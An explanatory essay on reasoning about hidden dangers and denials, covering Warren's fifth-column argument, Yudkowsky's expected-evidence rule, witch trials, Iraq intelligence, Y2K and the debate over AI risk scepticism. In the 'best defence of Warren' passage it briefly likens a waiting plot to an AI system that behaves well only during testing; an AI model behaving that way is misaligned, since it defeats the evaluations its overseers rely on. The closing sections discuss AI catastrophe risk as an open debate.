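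The army removed 120,000 people from their homes without reviewing individual cases, and held many of them behind barbed wire for years. Congress later set up the Commission on Wartime Relocation and Internment of Civilians, which found no documented act of espionage, sabotage or fifth-column activity by any Japanese American or resident Japanese alien on the West Coast. It blamed the removal on race prejudice, war hysteria and a failure of political leadership. In *Executive Order 9066*, a chapter of its report republished by the National Park Service, the commission wrote that it would be hard to find a "more vicious, less professional piece of military reasoning" than DeWitt's. Warren, by then a former chief justice of the United States, wrote that he deeply regretted the removal and his testimony in favour of it.

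The argument probably served more to answer the obvious objection to the removal than to cause it. Germany and Italy were also at war with the United States, and Warren did not claim that California's Germans and Italians had sabotaged anything either. By the same reasoning, the lack of sabotage should have been a sign of German and Italian plots too. Yet he told the committee that officials could reach fairly sound conclusions about the loyalty of the Germans and Italians but not about the Japanese.

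### How a lack of sabotage changes the odds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on reasoning and AI, used Warren's argument as an example in *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2007). (He took it from a textbook by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, which wrongly says that Warren was governor and was answering a question, when in fact he raised the matter himself.) Yudkowsky objects that a lack of sabotage is more likely without a fifth column than with one. Some fifth columns would wait before committing sabotage, but others would not, and without a fifth column no one would be planning any.

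Suppose an official puts the chance of a sabotage plot at 20%. If there is a plot, the chance of seeing no sabotage in the first ten weeks is 60%. If there is no plot, the chance is 99%, since a lone arsonist might still attack something. Out of 1,000 such situations, 200 would involve a plot, and 120 of those would have no sabotage in the first ten weeks. The other 800 would involve no plot, and 792 of those would have no sabotage. That makes 912 situations without sabotage, 120 of which involve a plot, so ten weeks without sabotage should lower the official's estimate from 20% to about 13%.

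Yudkowsky stresses that a lack of sabotage doesn't prove there is no fifth column, and that it may be very weak evidence if the plotters would rarely show themselves. But it still makes a fifth column less likely, and Warren was wrong to treat it as a sign that one existed.

In a second post, *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007), Yudkowsky gives the general rule. If *H* is the claim that there is a plot and *E* is the observation of sabotage, then

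P(*H*) = P(*H* | *E*) · P(*E*) + P(*H* | not *E*) · P(not *E*)

where P(*H* | *E*) means the probability of a plot once someone has seen sabotage. What people believe now must equal the average of what they might believe later, weighted by how likely they are to end up believing it. In the example, 88 of the 1,000 situations involve sabotage, and 80 of those involve a plot, so seeing sabotage would raise the official's belief to about 91%. The average is 8.8% of 91% plus 91.2% of 13%, which comes back to 20%.

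The official therefore expects either a likely small fall in belief or an unlikely large rise. Belief cannot rise in both cases. Warren would surely have become more confident of a plot after seeing sabotage, so to be consistent he had to become less confident after seeing none.

### The best defence of Warren

Warren can be read more charitably. He did not quite say that the quiet convinced him that there was a plot. He said it convinced him that "the sabotage that we are to get" had been timed, which takes the plot for granted and concerns only its schedule. To see whether this works, the 20% can be divided equally between a plot that acts at once and one that waits. A plot that acts at once has a 21% chance of producing no sabotage in ten weeks, and one that waits has a 99% chance. (The average is 60%, as before.)

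| | Belief before | Chance of no sabotage | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plot that acts at once | 10% | 21% | 2.3% |
| A plot that waits | 10% | 99% | 10.9% |
| Any plot | 20% | 60% | 13.2% |
| No plot | 80% | 99% | 86.8% |

Warren was right that the quiet makes a waiting plot more likely, but the chance of one rises by less than one percentage point, while the chance that there is any plot at all falls by almost seven. The quiet is equally likely whether there is a waiting plot or no plot, so it raises the probability of both by the same factor. It can show that any plot is the waiting kind, but it gives no reason to think that there is one. The same is true of any danger that would stay hidden until the right moment, including an AI system that behaves well only during testing.

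Warren's worry must have come from what he already believed. According to the history website Bunk, he was warning in the spring of 1941 that hostile powers were attempting fifth-column work in the United States. He told the committee that such work was part of Axis warfare everywhere and that anyone who doubted it was planned for California was living in "a fool's paradise". Suppose he saw a 90% chance of a plot that was waiting and a 5% chance of one that would act at once. Ten quiet weeks would then have lowered the total chance of a plot only from 95% to 94.8%. He could reasonably have stayed worried if the 95% was reasonable, but the quiet gave him no further reason to worry.

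Yudkowsky's claim that an absence of sabotage is always likelier without a fifth column has one exception, which a commenter on his post comes close to describing. Angry individuals might normally commit a few acts of sabotage by themselves, and a disciplined organisation might stop them to protect its plans. If so, quiet would be evidence of an organisation, much as a sudden end to petty theft might mean that a gang has taken over a street. Yudkowsky's claim is therefore an assumption about the world, though usually a safe one. To use the exception, Warren would have had to accept that a few scattered attacks would be evidence against an organised plot, which he seems unlikely to have done.

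The theory that saboteurs are waiting for an attack is also testable, because it predicts that they will act when the attack comes. Robert Shivers, the FBI's agent in charge in Hawaii, testified that nobody had committed sabotage there during the raid on Pearl Harbor. General Delos Emmons, who took command of the islands soon afterwards, wrote in *Memo from Delos Emmons to John J. McCloy* that there had been no known acts of sabotage, and that a lawyer who had promised evidence of disloyalty had produced only rumour and imagination. If a plot covering both places would have had an 80% chance of striking in Hawaii that day, the total in the table falls from 13% to about 3%.

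Lippmann cited Hawaii as support for the opposite conclusion. Frank Knox, the secretary of the navy, had told reporters after a short visit there that Hawaii had seen some of the most effective fifth-column work of the war. The claim was false, and Knox did not repeat it in his written report the next day, but newspapers ran it under headlines such as "Fifth Column Treachery Told". Nobody senior in the government promptly corrected it. As a result, many people on the West Coast believed that the waiting theory had passed its one test, in Hawaii, when it had failed.

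The people whose job was to look for spies were calmer. K. D. Ringle of naval intelligence, who had an effective network of Japanese American informants, thought that at most 3% of the ethnic Japanese in the country might act as saboteurs or spies, and that the authorities could identify them individually. J. Edgar Hoover thought the demand for mass removal came from political pressure rather than facts.

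### Witch trials in which every answer was guilt

Friedrich Spee, a German Jesuit who had heard the confessions of many people condemned as witches, described this kind of reasoning in *Cautio Criminalis* (1631). In the translation on Sacred Texts, a poor woman he calls Gaia is rumoured to be a witch. Her accusers count a bad life as evidence against her, but they also count a good one, because they say witches try to seem virtuous. Yudkowsky's second post lists more of these inferences. If she is afraid in prison, they say she has a guilty conscience, and if she is calm, they say she is putting on a bold front. If she runs away when she hears of the accusation, they take it as proof of guilt, and if she stays, they say the devil kept her from leaving.

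By the rule above, if one answer in a pair counts against Gaia, the other must count in her favour. If neither answer counts against her, the question is useless. Each step can sound sensible on its own, since some guilty people run away and others act calmly. Spee had seen enough cases to notice that the court drew the same conclusion from both. Yudkowsky suggests that scientists write down their predictions in advance for this reason. A judge who had to write down beforehand what an innocent woman would do could not have condemned her for doing it.

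Spee also noted that some commissioners were paid for every witch burned. According to the German Historical Institute, he thought torture made conviction practically certain. A confession is normally strong evidence because innocent people seldom confess. Under torture, however, innocent and guilty people both confess, so the court learns little more from a confession than from a denial.

Official doctrine was somewhat more careful. *Question VII* of the *Malleus Maleficarum*, a witch-hunting manual from the 1480s, tells a judge whose suspect denies everything to consider her bad reputation, the evidence of the deed and the words of witnesses, and to see whether they agree. The manual therefore required something besides the denial. But a bad reputation and hostile witnesses could easily come from the same rumour that started the case, and the judge would then be counting that rumour three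 times.

People who questioned the witch trials could become suspects themselves. In 1563 the physician Johann Weyer accepted that the devil was at work and that demons could deceive people with illusions, but he argued that the supposed witches could not harm their neighbours by such means and deserved leniency. The French jurist Jean Bodin added a refutation of Weyer to his book on witches in 1580. Besides disputing Weyer's medicine and law, Bodin suggested that Weyer was a witch himself, noting that he had studied under Agrippa, a well-known writer on magic.

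A witch might well argue that witches are harmless, but so would a physician who thought the courts were burning confused old women. Bodin's accusation was therefore weak evidence about Weyer. But it could frighten other doubters, and Spee published his book anonymously. When expressing doubt is dangerous, doubters keep quiet, so general agreement that a threat exists is no longer good evidence for it.

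### What a denial is worth

The *likelihood ratio* of an observation is its probability if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the old odds of the hypothesis by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio near 1 barely changes them.

An official might start out 20% sure that the dam's rumoured crack is real, which is odds of 1 to 4. The percentages below are guesses, but the differences between the rows are realistic.

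| What the official learns | Chance if the dam is cracked | Chance if it is sound | Likelihood ratio | New belief in a crack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner denies that there is a crack | 95% | 98% | 0.97 | 19.5% |
| The owner refuses to say either way | 5% | 2% | 2.5 | 38% |
| The owner blocks an independent inspection | 50% | 10% | 5 | 56% |
| The owner removes the county's inspection records | 20% | 1% | 20 | 83% |
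| The owner's engineers discuss a crack in private letters | 40% | 1% | 40 | 91% |

Almost every dam owner denies that there is a crack, whether or not there is one, so a denial hardly changes how likely a crack is. If anything, it is slightly reassuring, because a few owners of cracked dams will admit the truth. A refusal to deny can be informative, since owners of sound dams have little reason to refuse. A second denial from the owner's press office adds nothing, because the press office would repeat whatever the owner said.

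The better evidence comes from things that the owner of a sound dam would rarely do or write. Private reports by the cigarette companies' chemists were strong evidence about smoking, unlike the companies' public denials. The KGB's seizure of hospital records in Sverdlovsk was better evidence than anything the Soviet news agency wrote.

Even these ratios depend on the setting. A factory may refuse inspectors to protect a trade secret, and a military base will keep foreigners out whether or not it has an accident to hide. If nine out of ten owners of sound dams refused inspections, a refusal would be as uninformative as a denial. A refusal has to be compared with what innocent parties in the same position normally do.

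Lippmann reported as fact that enemy agents on land were communicating with Japanese ships. If true, this would have been very strong evidence of disloyalty, because loyal people would not signal enemy ships. DeWitt later made the same claim in his final report on the removal. But the Federal Communications Commission investigated and could not confirm any case, and its staff found that the army and navy were reporting each other's broadcasts as Japanese. In a memo to a colleague, the Justice Department official Edward Ennis complained of "numerous false statements" in DeWitt's report, including this one, and advised the government not to cite it as a justification for the removal.

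### When a conspiracy theory stops being credible

Real conspirators do hide evidence, so an investigator cannot drop a theory the first time that evidence fails to appear. In "Of Conspiracy Theories" (1999), the philosopher Brian Keeley pointed out that in most of science, nature does not try to mislead the researcher, and a theory that explains away every failed test is in trouble. But the officials behind Watergate did try to mislead investigators. Keeley therefore thought that explaining away contrary evidence was not enough reason to reject a conspiracy theory.

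Keeley proposed looking at what happens to the theory over time. As investigators, journalists and officials fail to find the plot, the theory's supporters have to assume that more and more of them are incompetent or involved. Eventually they must distrust so many people and institutions that they have little reason to believe anything they have not seen for themselves, including the facts they based the theory on. Keeley argued that the theory is then no longer worth believing.

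Other philosophers have objected to any general suspicion of conspiracy theories. Charles Pigden has pointed out that history is full of conspiracies, so a policy of disbelieving in them would leave people ignorant of much that governments have done. Lee Basham replied to Keeley that the test assumes public institutions deserve trust, which is often what is in dispute. Philosophers now use the term *particularism* for the view that each theory should be judged on its own evidence.

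The particularists are right that a theory isn't false just because it involves a conspiracy. People who said in 1960 that cigarette companies were conspiring to create doubt about the harms of smoking were correct. A large cover-up also doesn't need many liars, since most of the people who repeat a false story may believe it. Keeley's test is still useful for examining a particular case, because the number of people who would have to be wrong affects how likely the theory is to be true.

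How much several denials should lower someone's belief in a danger depends on whether the people making them checked independently. Suppose an inspector has a 20% chance of passing a cracked dam, through carelessness or bribery, and always passes a sound one. If three inspectors each take their own measurements, the chance that all of them pass a cracked dam is 0.8%. Someone who began with even odds of a crack should now put the chance of one at about 0.8%. If all three instead read the owner's figures, and those figures have a 20% chance of hiding a crack, the three approvals count as only one, and the chance of a crack is about 17%. Someone who suspects a cover-up can reasonably ask where the inspectors got their numbers, but it is less reasonable to respond to each new set of independent measurements by claiming that another inspector is part of the cover-up.

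### Telling honest doubt from a campaign

Someone who denies a threat may be an honest doubter, a paid campaigner or an honest person repeating what a campaigner said. Public statements rarely show which, but there is other evidence to check.

The most decisive evidence is whether the speaker says the same thing in private. The public eventually learned about the cigarette companies from such evidence, but it usually takes a lawsuit or a leak to obtain, often decades too late. Until then, it helps to look at what the speaker does when the question could be settled, because an honest doubter normally wants the decisive test and will help others carry it out. Matthew Meselson, though wrong about the Soviet meat story, kept asking to take investigators to Sverdlovsk, whereas the tobacco industry's committee mostly paid for research that could not settle the question.

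Another check is whether the person applies the same standard of evidence to both sides. A careful sceptic who rejects a frightening study because it is small will also reject a small reassuring one, whereas a campaigner tends to demand near-certainty from one side and repeat whatever comes from the other. This is easy to check from the person's published statements, but committed people on every side of a dispute apply uneven standards to some extent without being dishonest.

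It also helps to ask doubters what would change their minds, preferably before the evidence arrives, and then watch what they do. As with the oil executives, a change of position is suspicious mainly when doubters keep giving new reasons for the same advice.

A speaker's funding is weaker evidence than people tend to think. Hidden funding is a good reason to look more closely, especially if the speaker hid it, but a company with a safe product will also pay people to defend it, and some of a campaign's most useful allies take no money. Checking who pays is most informative when it uncovers something else, such as a contract that lets the sponsor suppress unwelcome results.

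All of these checks are about the speaker, and a speaker who fails them can still be right. In the dam example, evidence of a campaign should raise suspicion of a crack only to the extent that owners of cracked dams run such campaigns more often than owners of sound dams.

People who warn of a threat should face the same questions. Warren would have taken sabotage as proof of a plot, and he took its absence as the most ominous sign of one, so he could not have named a result that would have reassured him. When a congressman asked whether Japanese farmers might have bought land near aircraft factories simply because they were shrewd investors, Warren answered, "that could be". When pressed, he said he had no knowledge of the matter but doubted it, and he then told the committee that there was a pattern.

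## False alarms, invented dangers, and useful versus true beliefs

People who don't believe in a threat do less about it, whether or not it exists. If it doesn't exist, their disbelief saves them wasted effort. The fact that disbelief weakens the response therefore doesn't show whether the threat is real. Judging whether a denial does harm requires some idea of how likely the danger is, and of how much harm would come from ignoring a real danger or acting on a false one.

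### What a false alarm costs

The farmer with the 1,000-pound barn can imagine a danger or overlook one. A farmer who believes the chance of fire is 50% spends 39.1 pounds on precautions, which is all wasted if the barn could never have burned. A farmer who believes the chance is 1% spends nothing, and if it is really 50%, can expect to lose 500 pounds, about 451 more than a well-informed neighbour. Overlooking the danger therefore seems to cost more than eleven times as much as imagining it.

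People who defend an alarm often stop there and conclude that it is better to be safe than sorry. But the 39.1 pounds assume that there is no danger and the 451 assume that there is a great one. For a fair comparison, both farmers have to face the same true chance of fire:

| True chance of fire | Expected cost for a farmer who believes 50% (pounds) | Expected cost for a farmer who believes 1% (pounds) |
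|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.1 | 0 |
| 1% | 39.3 | 10 |
| 4% | 39.9 | 40 |
| 10% | 41.1 | 100 |
| 50% | 49.1 | 500 |

The two farmers do about equally badly when the true chance is 4%. The worried farmer is better off if the chance is higher, and the gap soon becomes large. If it is lower, the unworried farmer is better off by at most 39.1 pounds. But false alarms add up, and a farmer who spends 39.1 pounds on each of twelve imaginary dangers has lost more than the 451 pounds at stake in the real one.

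In the model, the only downside of a precaution is its price, but some precautions do much more harm, such as the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast.

### Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, had biological weapons and mobile facilities for making them, and probably held up to 500 metric tons of chemical weapons. The United States and Britain invaded the following March, and investigators who then searched the country found none of this. A presidential commission called the assessments "all wrong" in *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of its 2005 report.

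The commission traced the error partly to an earlier, successful cover-up. After the Gulf War of 1991, the agencies discovered that Iraq had hidden a nuclear programme far larger than they had suspected. Over the next decade, their reasonable suspicion that Iraq was hiding weapons again became a presumption, and some analysts began to treat contrary evidence as a sign of concealment. When Iraq tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, most agencies decided it wanted them for enriching uranium. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Iraq truthfully said they were for rockets, but analysts called this a "cover story", making the proof claim about a true denial. Nearly everything the agencies believed about the mobile biological facilities came from a single source, code-named Curveball, who had made it up.

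Politicians then expressed more confidence than the agencies had. *Statement by Sir John Chilcot* (Chilcot, 2016) presents the findings of the official British inquiry, which concluded that Tony Blair's government had described the threat "with a certainty that was not justified", both in Parliament and in a September 2002 dossier. *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe* (Crail, 2008) reports on the US Senate Intelligence Committee's comparison of officials' speeches with the intelligence they had at the time. The committee found that the intelligence supported many of their general statements about Iraq's weapons, though officials sometimes sounded surer than the analysts. The intelligence did not support the claim that Iraq had underground weapons facilities beyond the reach of air strikes, and it contradicted the suggestion that Saddam Hussein was prepared to give such weapons to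 terrorists.

The inquiries found less evidence of deliberate lying than many critics of the war expected. On 17 March 2003, the chairman of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee was still advising Blair that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. The Conversation's *Chilcot scolds Britain's intelligence community for its role in the Iraq war* says the charge that Blair lied appears to be false, although the dossier's foreword reflected Blair's beliefs rather than the committee's view. The American commission found no sign of political pressure on the weapons assessments. In *Prewar Iraq Intelligence*, the Senate committee's chairman, Rockefeller (2008), said that officials had pressed analysts on a different matter, linking Iraq to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Rockefeller's committee did not judge why officials had made unsupported statements, and Republican members objected that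 it had not let those officials respond.

In the last months before the war, from November 2002 to February 2003, United Nations inspectors carried out more than 760 inspections at about 500 sites and reported no evidence of active chemical or biological programmes or a revived nuclear one. According to Crail, neither the agencies nor the Bush administration seems to have reassessed the October estimate in response.

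By July 2009 the invasion and the instability that followed had killed at least 150,000 Iraqis, most of them civilians, and the conflict had killed more than 200 British citizens. Chilcot concluded that Iraq had posed no imminent threat and that containment could have continued for some time. Blair had also received warnings that an invasion would increase the threat to Britain from al-Qaeda and might put any Iraqi weapons into the hands of terrorists, so invading could have made the danger worse even if the weapons had existed.

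### Whether inventing a danger is like denying one

Curveball and the cigarette companies both deceived people about a danger, and so led them to put the wrong amount of effort into stopping it. Someone who invents a danger can also have the same sort of motive as someone who denies one. Rockefeller said that the Iraqi National Congress, a group of exiles opposed to Saddam Hussein, had used defectors to feed the Americans false information about weapons and terrorism. This reverses the strategy claim, because the group spread belief in a threat to bring about the countermeasure it wanted.

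People who exaggerate a danger and people who hide one also use similar methods. The Bush administration could declassify the reports that supported its case, while anyone who disclosed the others risked prosecution. A company that shares only the favourable studies misleads people in much the same way. Uncertainty also helps both sides, because a denier can point out that nobody has proved the danger, and an alarmist can point out that nobody has ruled it out.

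Invented dangers should be harder to sell than denial, because an alarmist has to persuade people to do something expensive, while a denier usually wants them to carry on as they are. This did not help much in 2003, before the invasion of Iraq. Invented dangers are also harder to expose. Ignoring a real danger tends to cause visible harm, as smoking did, but when an imaginary danger causes none, its inventor can credit the precautions. Iraq was unusual because the invasion let investigators look everywhere and find that the danger had not been real. Normally no such search is possible, and honest people who have prevented a real disaster then have the same difficulty as those who made one up in proving that their precautions worked.

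### The year 2000 problem

In the 1960s, when computer storage was very expensive, programmers saved space by writing years with two digits. The habit persisted, and by the 1990s it was clear that many machines would read 00 as 1900, and that a great many might fail on the same night. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion to $500 billion checking and repairing them, about $100 billion of it in the United States. Very few problems occurred on 1 January 2000.

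Many people concluded that the Y2K problem had been a hoax. *What Is Today's Most Important Unreported Story?* (Arthur, 2000) told a parable about a German town that hired rat preventers at great expense before the year 1000. No rats came, and the embarrassed town leaders summoned the preventers to explain why so much money had been spent on rats that did not exist. John Koskinen, who coordinated the American Y2K effort, complained to American RadioWorks in *Separating Hype from Reality* that he could have been a hero only if half the world had stopped and he had somehow restarted it.

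The Y2K faults were real. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) lists some that engineers found in time. Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired. A Swedish nuclear utility set its reactor's computers forward to 1 January 2000 as a test, and the reactor shut down. The US Coast Guard found errors that would have disabled ships' steering.

Other faults were missed. The most serious in Britain was in a program that nine hospitals used to assess the risk of Down's syndrome. From January 2000 it miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 received wrong results, including women at high risk who were told that they needed no further tests. A video shop in New York State charged a customer $91,250 because its computer recorded a film as a hundred years overdue. Some repairs caused new failures, including one that stopped the Pentagon from processing satellite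 intelligence for two and a half hours.

It is harder to say whether the work was worth the money. Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, argues that most of the spending was wasted. Italy's official body did not meet until February 1999, and the country repaired only critical systems, yet it had little more trouble than Australia, which spent an estimated A$12 billion. Small businesses and schools that had done nothing also reopened with few problems. In Quiggin's view, organisations should have repaired beforehand only the few systems that could not be allowed to stop, and fixed the rest if they failed.

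*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, judged the spending necessary but admitted that the lack of trouble abroad was "somewhat surprising". The committee suggested that late starters had benefited from the tools and experience of countries that began early, and had done more in the last two months than anyone realised. Thomas adds that automated tools cut the cost of repairing a line of code from a dollar or two to a few pennies. Quiggin replies that if countries could safely wait for others to do the work, Australia should have waited too. That is a fair point about Australia, but not every country could have waited for others.

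Italy is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it did take some action. According to figures Thomas quotes, it spent $2.5 billion in 1999, or about $97 per telephone line, compared with $195 in the United States. The gap over the whole decade was probably wider, since the Americans started earlier. Even so, Italy's experience supports doing less rather than doing nothing, and Quiggin's own proposal included a vigorous effort on critical systems.

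The best evidence of exaggeration concerns the chips inside lifts, vehicles and factory equipment. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2% to 3% of them to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, tests suggested that 0.001% would. According to Barton in the New Zealand Herald, the market research company IDC later estimated that overstating the problem had cost $70 billion, about a fifth of what IDC thought the world had spent. The chairman of New Zealand's year 2000 commission called this flawed logic because it relied on countries such as Bulgaria and Vietnam, which depended much less on computers.

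Neither main source is neutral. Thomas led the year 2000 work at the consultancy Deloitte & Touche, and Quiggin had publicly predicted in 1999 that the bug might never cause trouble. They disagree less than they seem to, because both think that critical systems needed repair and that somebody oversold the rest of the work. The repairs to those systems were probably worth the money, but much of the other work probably was not. When Quiggin sat on the board of a government body that mostly produced reports, official advice included checking the microwave ovens.

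Koskinen, in USINFO's *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), took the quiet night as a sign that the repairs had succeeded, while the public took it as a sign that there had been nothing to repair. A quiet night was about equally likely in either case, so its likelihood ratio was close to 1 and it settles almost nothing. Tests with the clocks set forward were much more informative. So were comparisons with places that had taken fewer precautions, but hardly anyone did those comparisons properly. Quiggin, looking back after 25 years in *Y2K*, observes that there was almost no serious research on the costs and benefits, and that few people have changed their minds.

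Quiggin blames the overspending mainly on lopsided incentives. A manager who proposed waiting for failures would have got little credit for the savings and all the blame for a breakdown, perhaps in court. Proposing to check everything carried no such risk, because if nothing went wrong, the programme could be given the credit. The cigarette companies' incentives were roughly the reverse, because the people who decided to deny the danger made money by doing so, while smokers bore most of the harm.

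### Pascal's wager and the demand for evidence

The harm that disbelief can cause may seem like a reason to believe. The best-known argument of this kind is Blaise Pascal's wager, in the *Pensées* (1670). Pascal reasoned that believers gain an infinite reward if God exists and lose little if he doesn't. Any chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss, so he concluded that a sensible person should believe even without proof. Pascal knew that people cannot believe at will, and advised them to start by acting like believers, taking holy water and having masses said, until belief followed.

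A familiar objection is that the same reasoning supports any religion that promises an infinite reward. Diderot remarked that an imam could use it too. The problem with ordinary dangers is simpler, because no belief does better than the true one in the farmer's model. If the chance of fire is 1%, a farmer who believes it is 50%, to be safe, pays 39.3 pounds instead of 10. Disbelief harms people only to the extent that the danger is real, so anyone who cites the harm as a reason to believe has already assumed that the danger is real, which is the point in dispute.

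Many philosophers also think that a benefit is the wrong kind of reason for a belief. A large prize for believing that the dam is cracked would give people a motive to believe it, but no evidence that it is true. W. K. Clifford defended a strict version of this view in "The Ethics of Belief" (1877), arguing that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. His example was a shipowner who stifles his doubts about an old ship, sincerely comes to believe that it is safe, and collects the insurance when it sinks with its passengers. In Clifford's view, the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had survived. Under this rule, disbelieving in a threat for convenience is as wrong as believing in one because the belief is useful.

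There is one good case for exaggerating a danger. People who bear only part of a loss, as with an infectious disease, take too few precautions, and an official could correct this by making the danger sound worse than it is. Thomas says some of the exaggeration about the year 2000 computer problem was necessary to get people's attention. But he also complains that people now cite the episode as a reason to ignore experts' warnings about climate change. If he is right, the exaggeration that helped get computers repaired has made a later and probably larger danger harder to address.

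### How much evidence to demand

The philosopher Richard Rudner made a more modest argument, which considers the harm a mistake would do but doesn't treat it as evidence. In "The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments" (1953), he pointed out that evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. He argued that this decision should depend on how bad a mistake would be. For example, people should want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

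Heather Douglas, in "Inductive Risk and Values in Science" (2000), extended this to decisions that scientists make long before they reach a conclusion. In one of her examples, pathologists counted different numbers of tumours on the same slides of liver tissue from rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Calling the borderline cases cancerous will raise more false alarms, while calling them harmless will miss more real dangers. Douglas argued that because both choices carry risk, scientists should consider what each error would do to people.

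The farmer's figures show how such a standard could work. Suppose there is a rumour that the barn's wiring is faulty, and the chance of fire is 50% if the rumour is true and zero if it is false. Full precautions waste 39.1 pounds if the rumour is false and save about 451 pounds if it is true. If the farmer can take only full precautions or none, the farmer should take them when the chance that the rumour is true is above 39.1 / (39.1 + 451), or about 8%.

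Rudner's argument differs from Pascal's because the stakes change how much evidence is enough, but not the evidence itself. It doesn't excuse the officials who warned about Iraq, even though overlooking a nuclear weapon would be a terrible mistake. They also had to consider the harm of a false alarm, which is very great when it leads to war, and the argument doesn't allow anyone to describe a suspicion as a certainty.

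Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, objected in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses at all. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to whoever has to act. The same batch of vaccine might go to children or to animals, so no single standard of proof would suit every use. Rudner had anticipated this objection and answered that a scientist who reports a probability has still accepted that the probability is correct. Douglas's slides make this answer more persuasive, because any probability would be based on numbers affected by the pathologists' choices. Still, a report of "about 10%" leaves people much freer to weigh the consequences for themselves than a report of "safe" or "dangerous".

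### Acting on a danger without believing in it

A farmer can, without contradiction, act on a rumour with a 10% chance of being true and still think it is probably false, just as people insure their houses without usually expecting them to burn down. The farmer can also take partial precautions. A 10% chance that the wiring is faulty means a 5% chance of fire, for which the best amount to spend is 16.1 pounds. The expected cost is then 26.1 pounds, compared with 50 for doing nothing and 40.1 for full precautions.

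A weakness of this approach is that a large enough loss can justify some spending on almost any story. If the barn were worth a million pounds, precautions would be worthwhile at any chance of fire above 0.001%, and nobody can estimate such a small probability reliably. A person who wanted the farmer's money would only have to describe a bigger disaster. Pascal's difficulty then returns even with finite losses, because equally unlikely stories may recommend opposite precautions. Some evidence has to favour one story over the others before the size of the loss it describes can count for much.

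Within those limits, people who act on small probabilities are harder to mislead with manufactured doubt. The cigarette companies told smokers that nobody had proved the link with cancer, which reassures only people who wait for proof. To reassure someone who would quit over a one-in-ten chance of a fatal disease, the companies would have had to persuade them that the chance was negligible, and by 1954 they had very little evidence for that.

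## Claims that the danger from advanced AI is fictitious

The argument is harder to apply to *advanced AI* than to a dam, which engineers can inspect, or to the spores in Sverdlovsk, which Matthew Meselson's team eventually traced, because nobody can examine a machine that does not exist yet. Advanced AI here means AI systems at or beyond the present frontier, including possible systems much more capable than people. Some of the people building these systems say publicly that the systems could kill everyone. Other people, including the president of the United States, have called that danger a hoax. A few researchers compared such doubts with the tobacco industry's campaign years before the dispute reached the White House.

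### Baum's warning about politicised doubt

In 2018 Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophes, asked whether companies and their allies might one day use doubt about superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) the way cigarette companies had used doubt that smoking causes cancer. He took no position on whether doubt about superintelligence was justified. He distinguished *intellectual scepticism*, which aims at better understanding, from *politicised scepticism*, which people voice in public for some other purpose, and he accepted that one statement can have both motives.

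Baum found only hints of politicised scepticism at the time. Sceptics were not paying for advertising campaigns, and they mostly argued politely, often in academic journals. One exception was the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who quoted a comparison between Donald Trump and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher concerned about superintelligence, and later apologised for it.

Some of the hints came from AI academics. Their field had twice lost funding after extravagant promises ended in disappointment, so they had a reason to play down talk of superintelligence to avoid more cuts. Baum also mentioned the psychologist Steven Pinker, whose doubts seemed to support a larger story about human progress, though Baum said he did not know Pinker's motives. Executives such as Mark Zuckerberg had a more obvious interest in making AI sound harmless, because politicians were already unhappy with Facebook.

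Baum thought politicised scepticism would probably grow if AI became very profitable and regulation threatened the profits. Companies could already draw on the words of many sceptics, even sincere ones. The uncertainty would also last, because nobody can safely test whether a superintelligence would be catastrophic. He noted that only two of 45 projects to build human-level AI had dismissed the risks, but did not find this very reassuring, since Exxon's scientists had also accepted climate change while the company's publicity cast doubt on it.

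He expected such a campaign to work unusually well. The people who best understand advanced AI are the ones building it, as if the agronomists who grew tobacco had also been the experts on whether it caused cancer. Experts are less likely to agree on the ideas about intelligence behind AI forecasts than on the fairly simple physics behind climate forecasts. Some AI companies also run the websites where people get their news.

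Baum's distinction concerns a speaker's purpose, not whether the speaker is right. By the same test, many warnings about AI are also politicised. An executive who publishes an essay in favour of a law, for example, is pursuing something other than better understanding.

### Yampolskiy and "AI risk denial"

Three years later, *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) did take a side. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, had been using the phrase "AI risk denier" since 2015. He defined AI risk denial as denial, dismissal or unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk, wording he adapted from accounts of climate change denial.

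His argument is a version of the effect claim. Climate denial delayed government action, and he thinks misplaced doubt about AI likewise keeps safety research short of resources. He expects the consequences to be worse because there may be less time. Warming happens over a century, but he says an AI system that improved itself very quickly would be like the temperature rising by 100 degrees in a week. He also points out that many AI researchers and executives would lose money or standing if they accepted that their product was dangerous, and recalls that tobacco and oil companies gave false assurances for years.

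The claim about resources rests largely on the comparison with climate change. By his own account, new research centres on AI safety were opening at leading universities, so doubt had not stopped the work, though it may have slowed it.

The larger problem is with the consensus, which Yampolskiy describes at one point as the consensus "of the AI Safety community". People usually join that community because they are already worried about AI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the agreement of lung specialists in the 1950s, who did not enter their field out of worry about cigarettes. A panel of AI experts in 2009 was sceptical overall about humans losing control of AI on a large scale, and Baum thought in 2018 that there was no consensus.

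Yampolskiy also applies his standard of expertise unevenly. He discounts the doubts of most AI researchers on the reasonable ground that knowing how to build AI does not make someone an expert on its safety, just as an expert on cement may not know where to put emergency exits. But he also cites open letters signed by thousands of AI practitioners as proof of the consensus, and most of the signatories were presumably not safety experts either.

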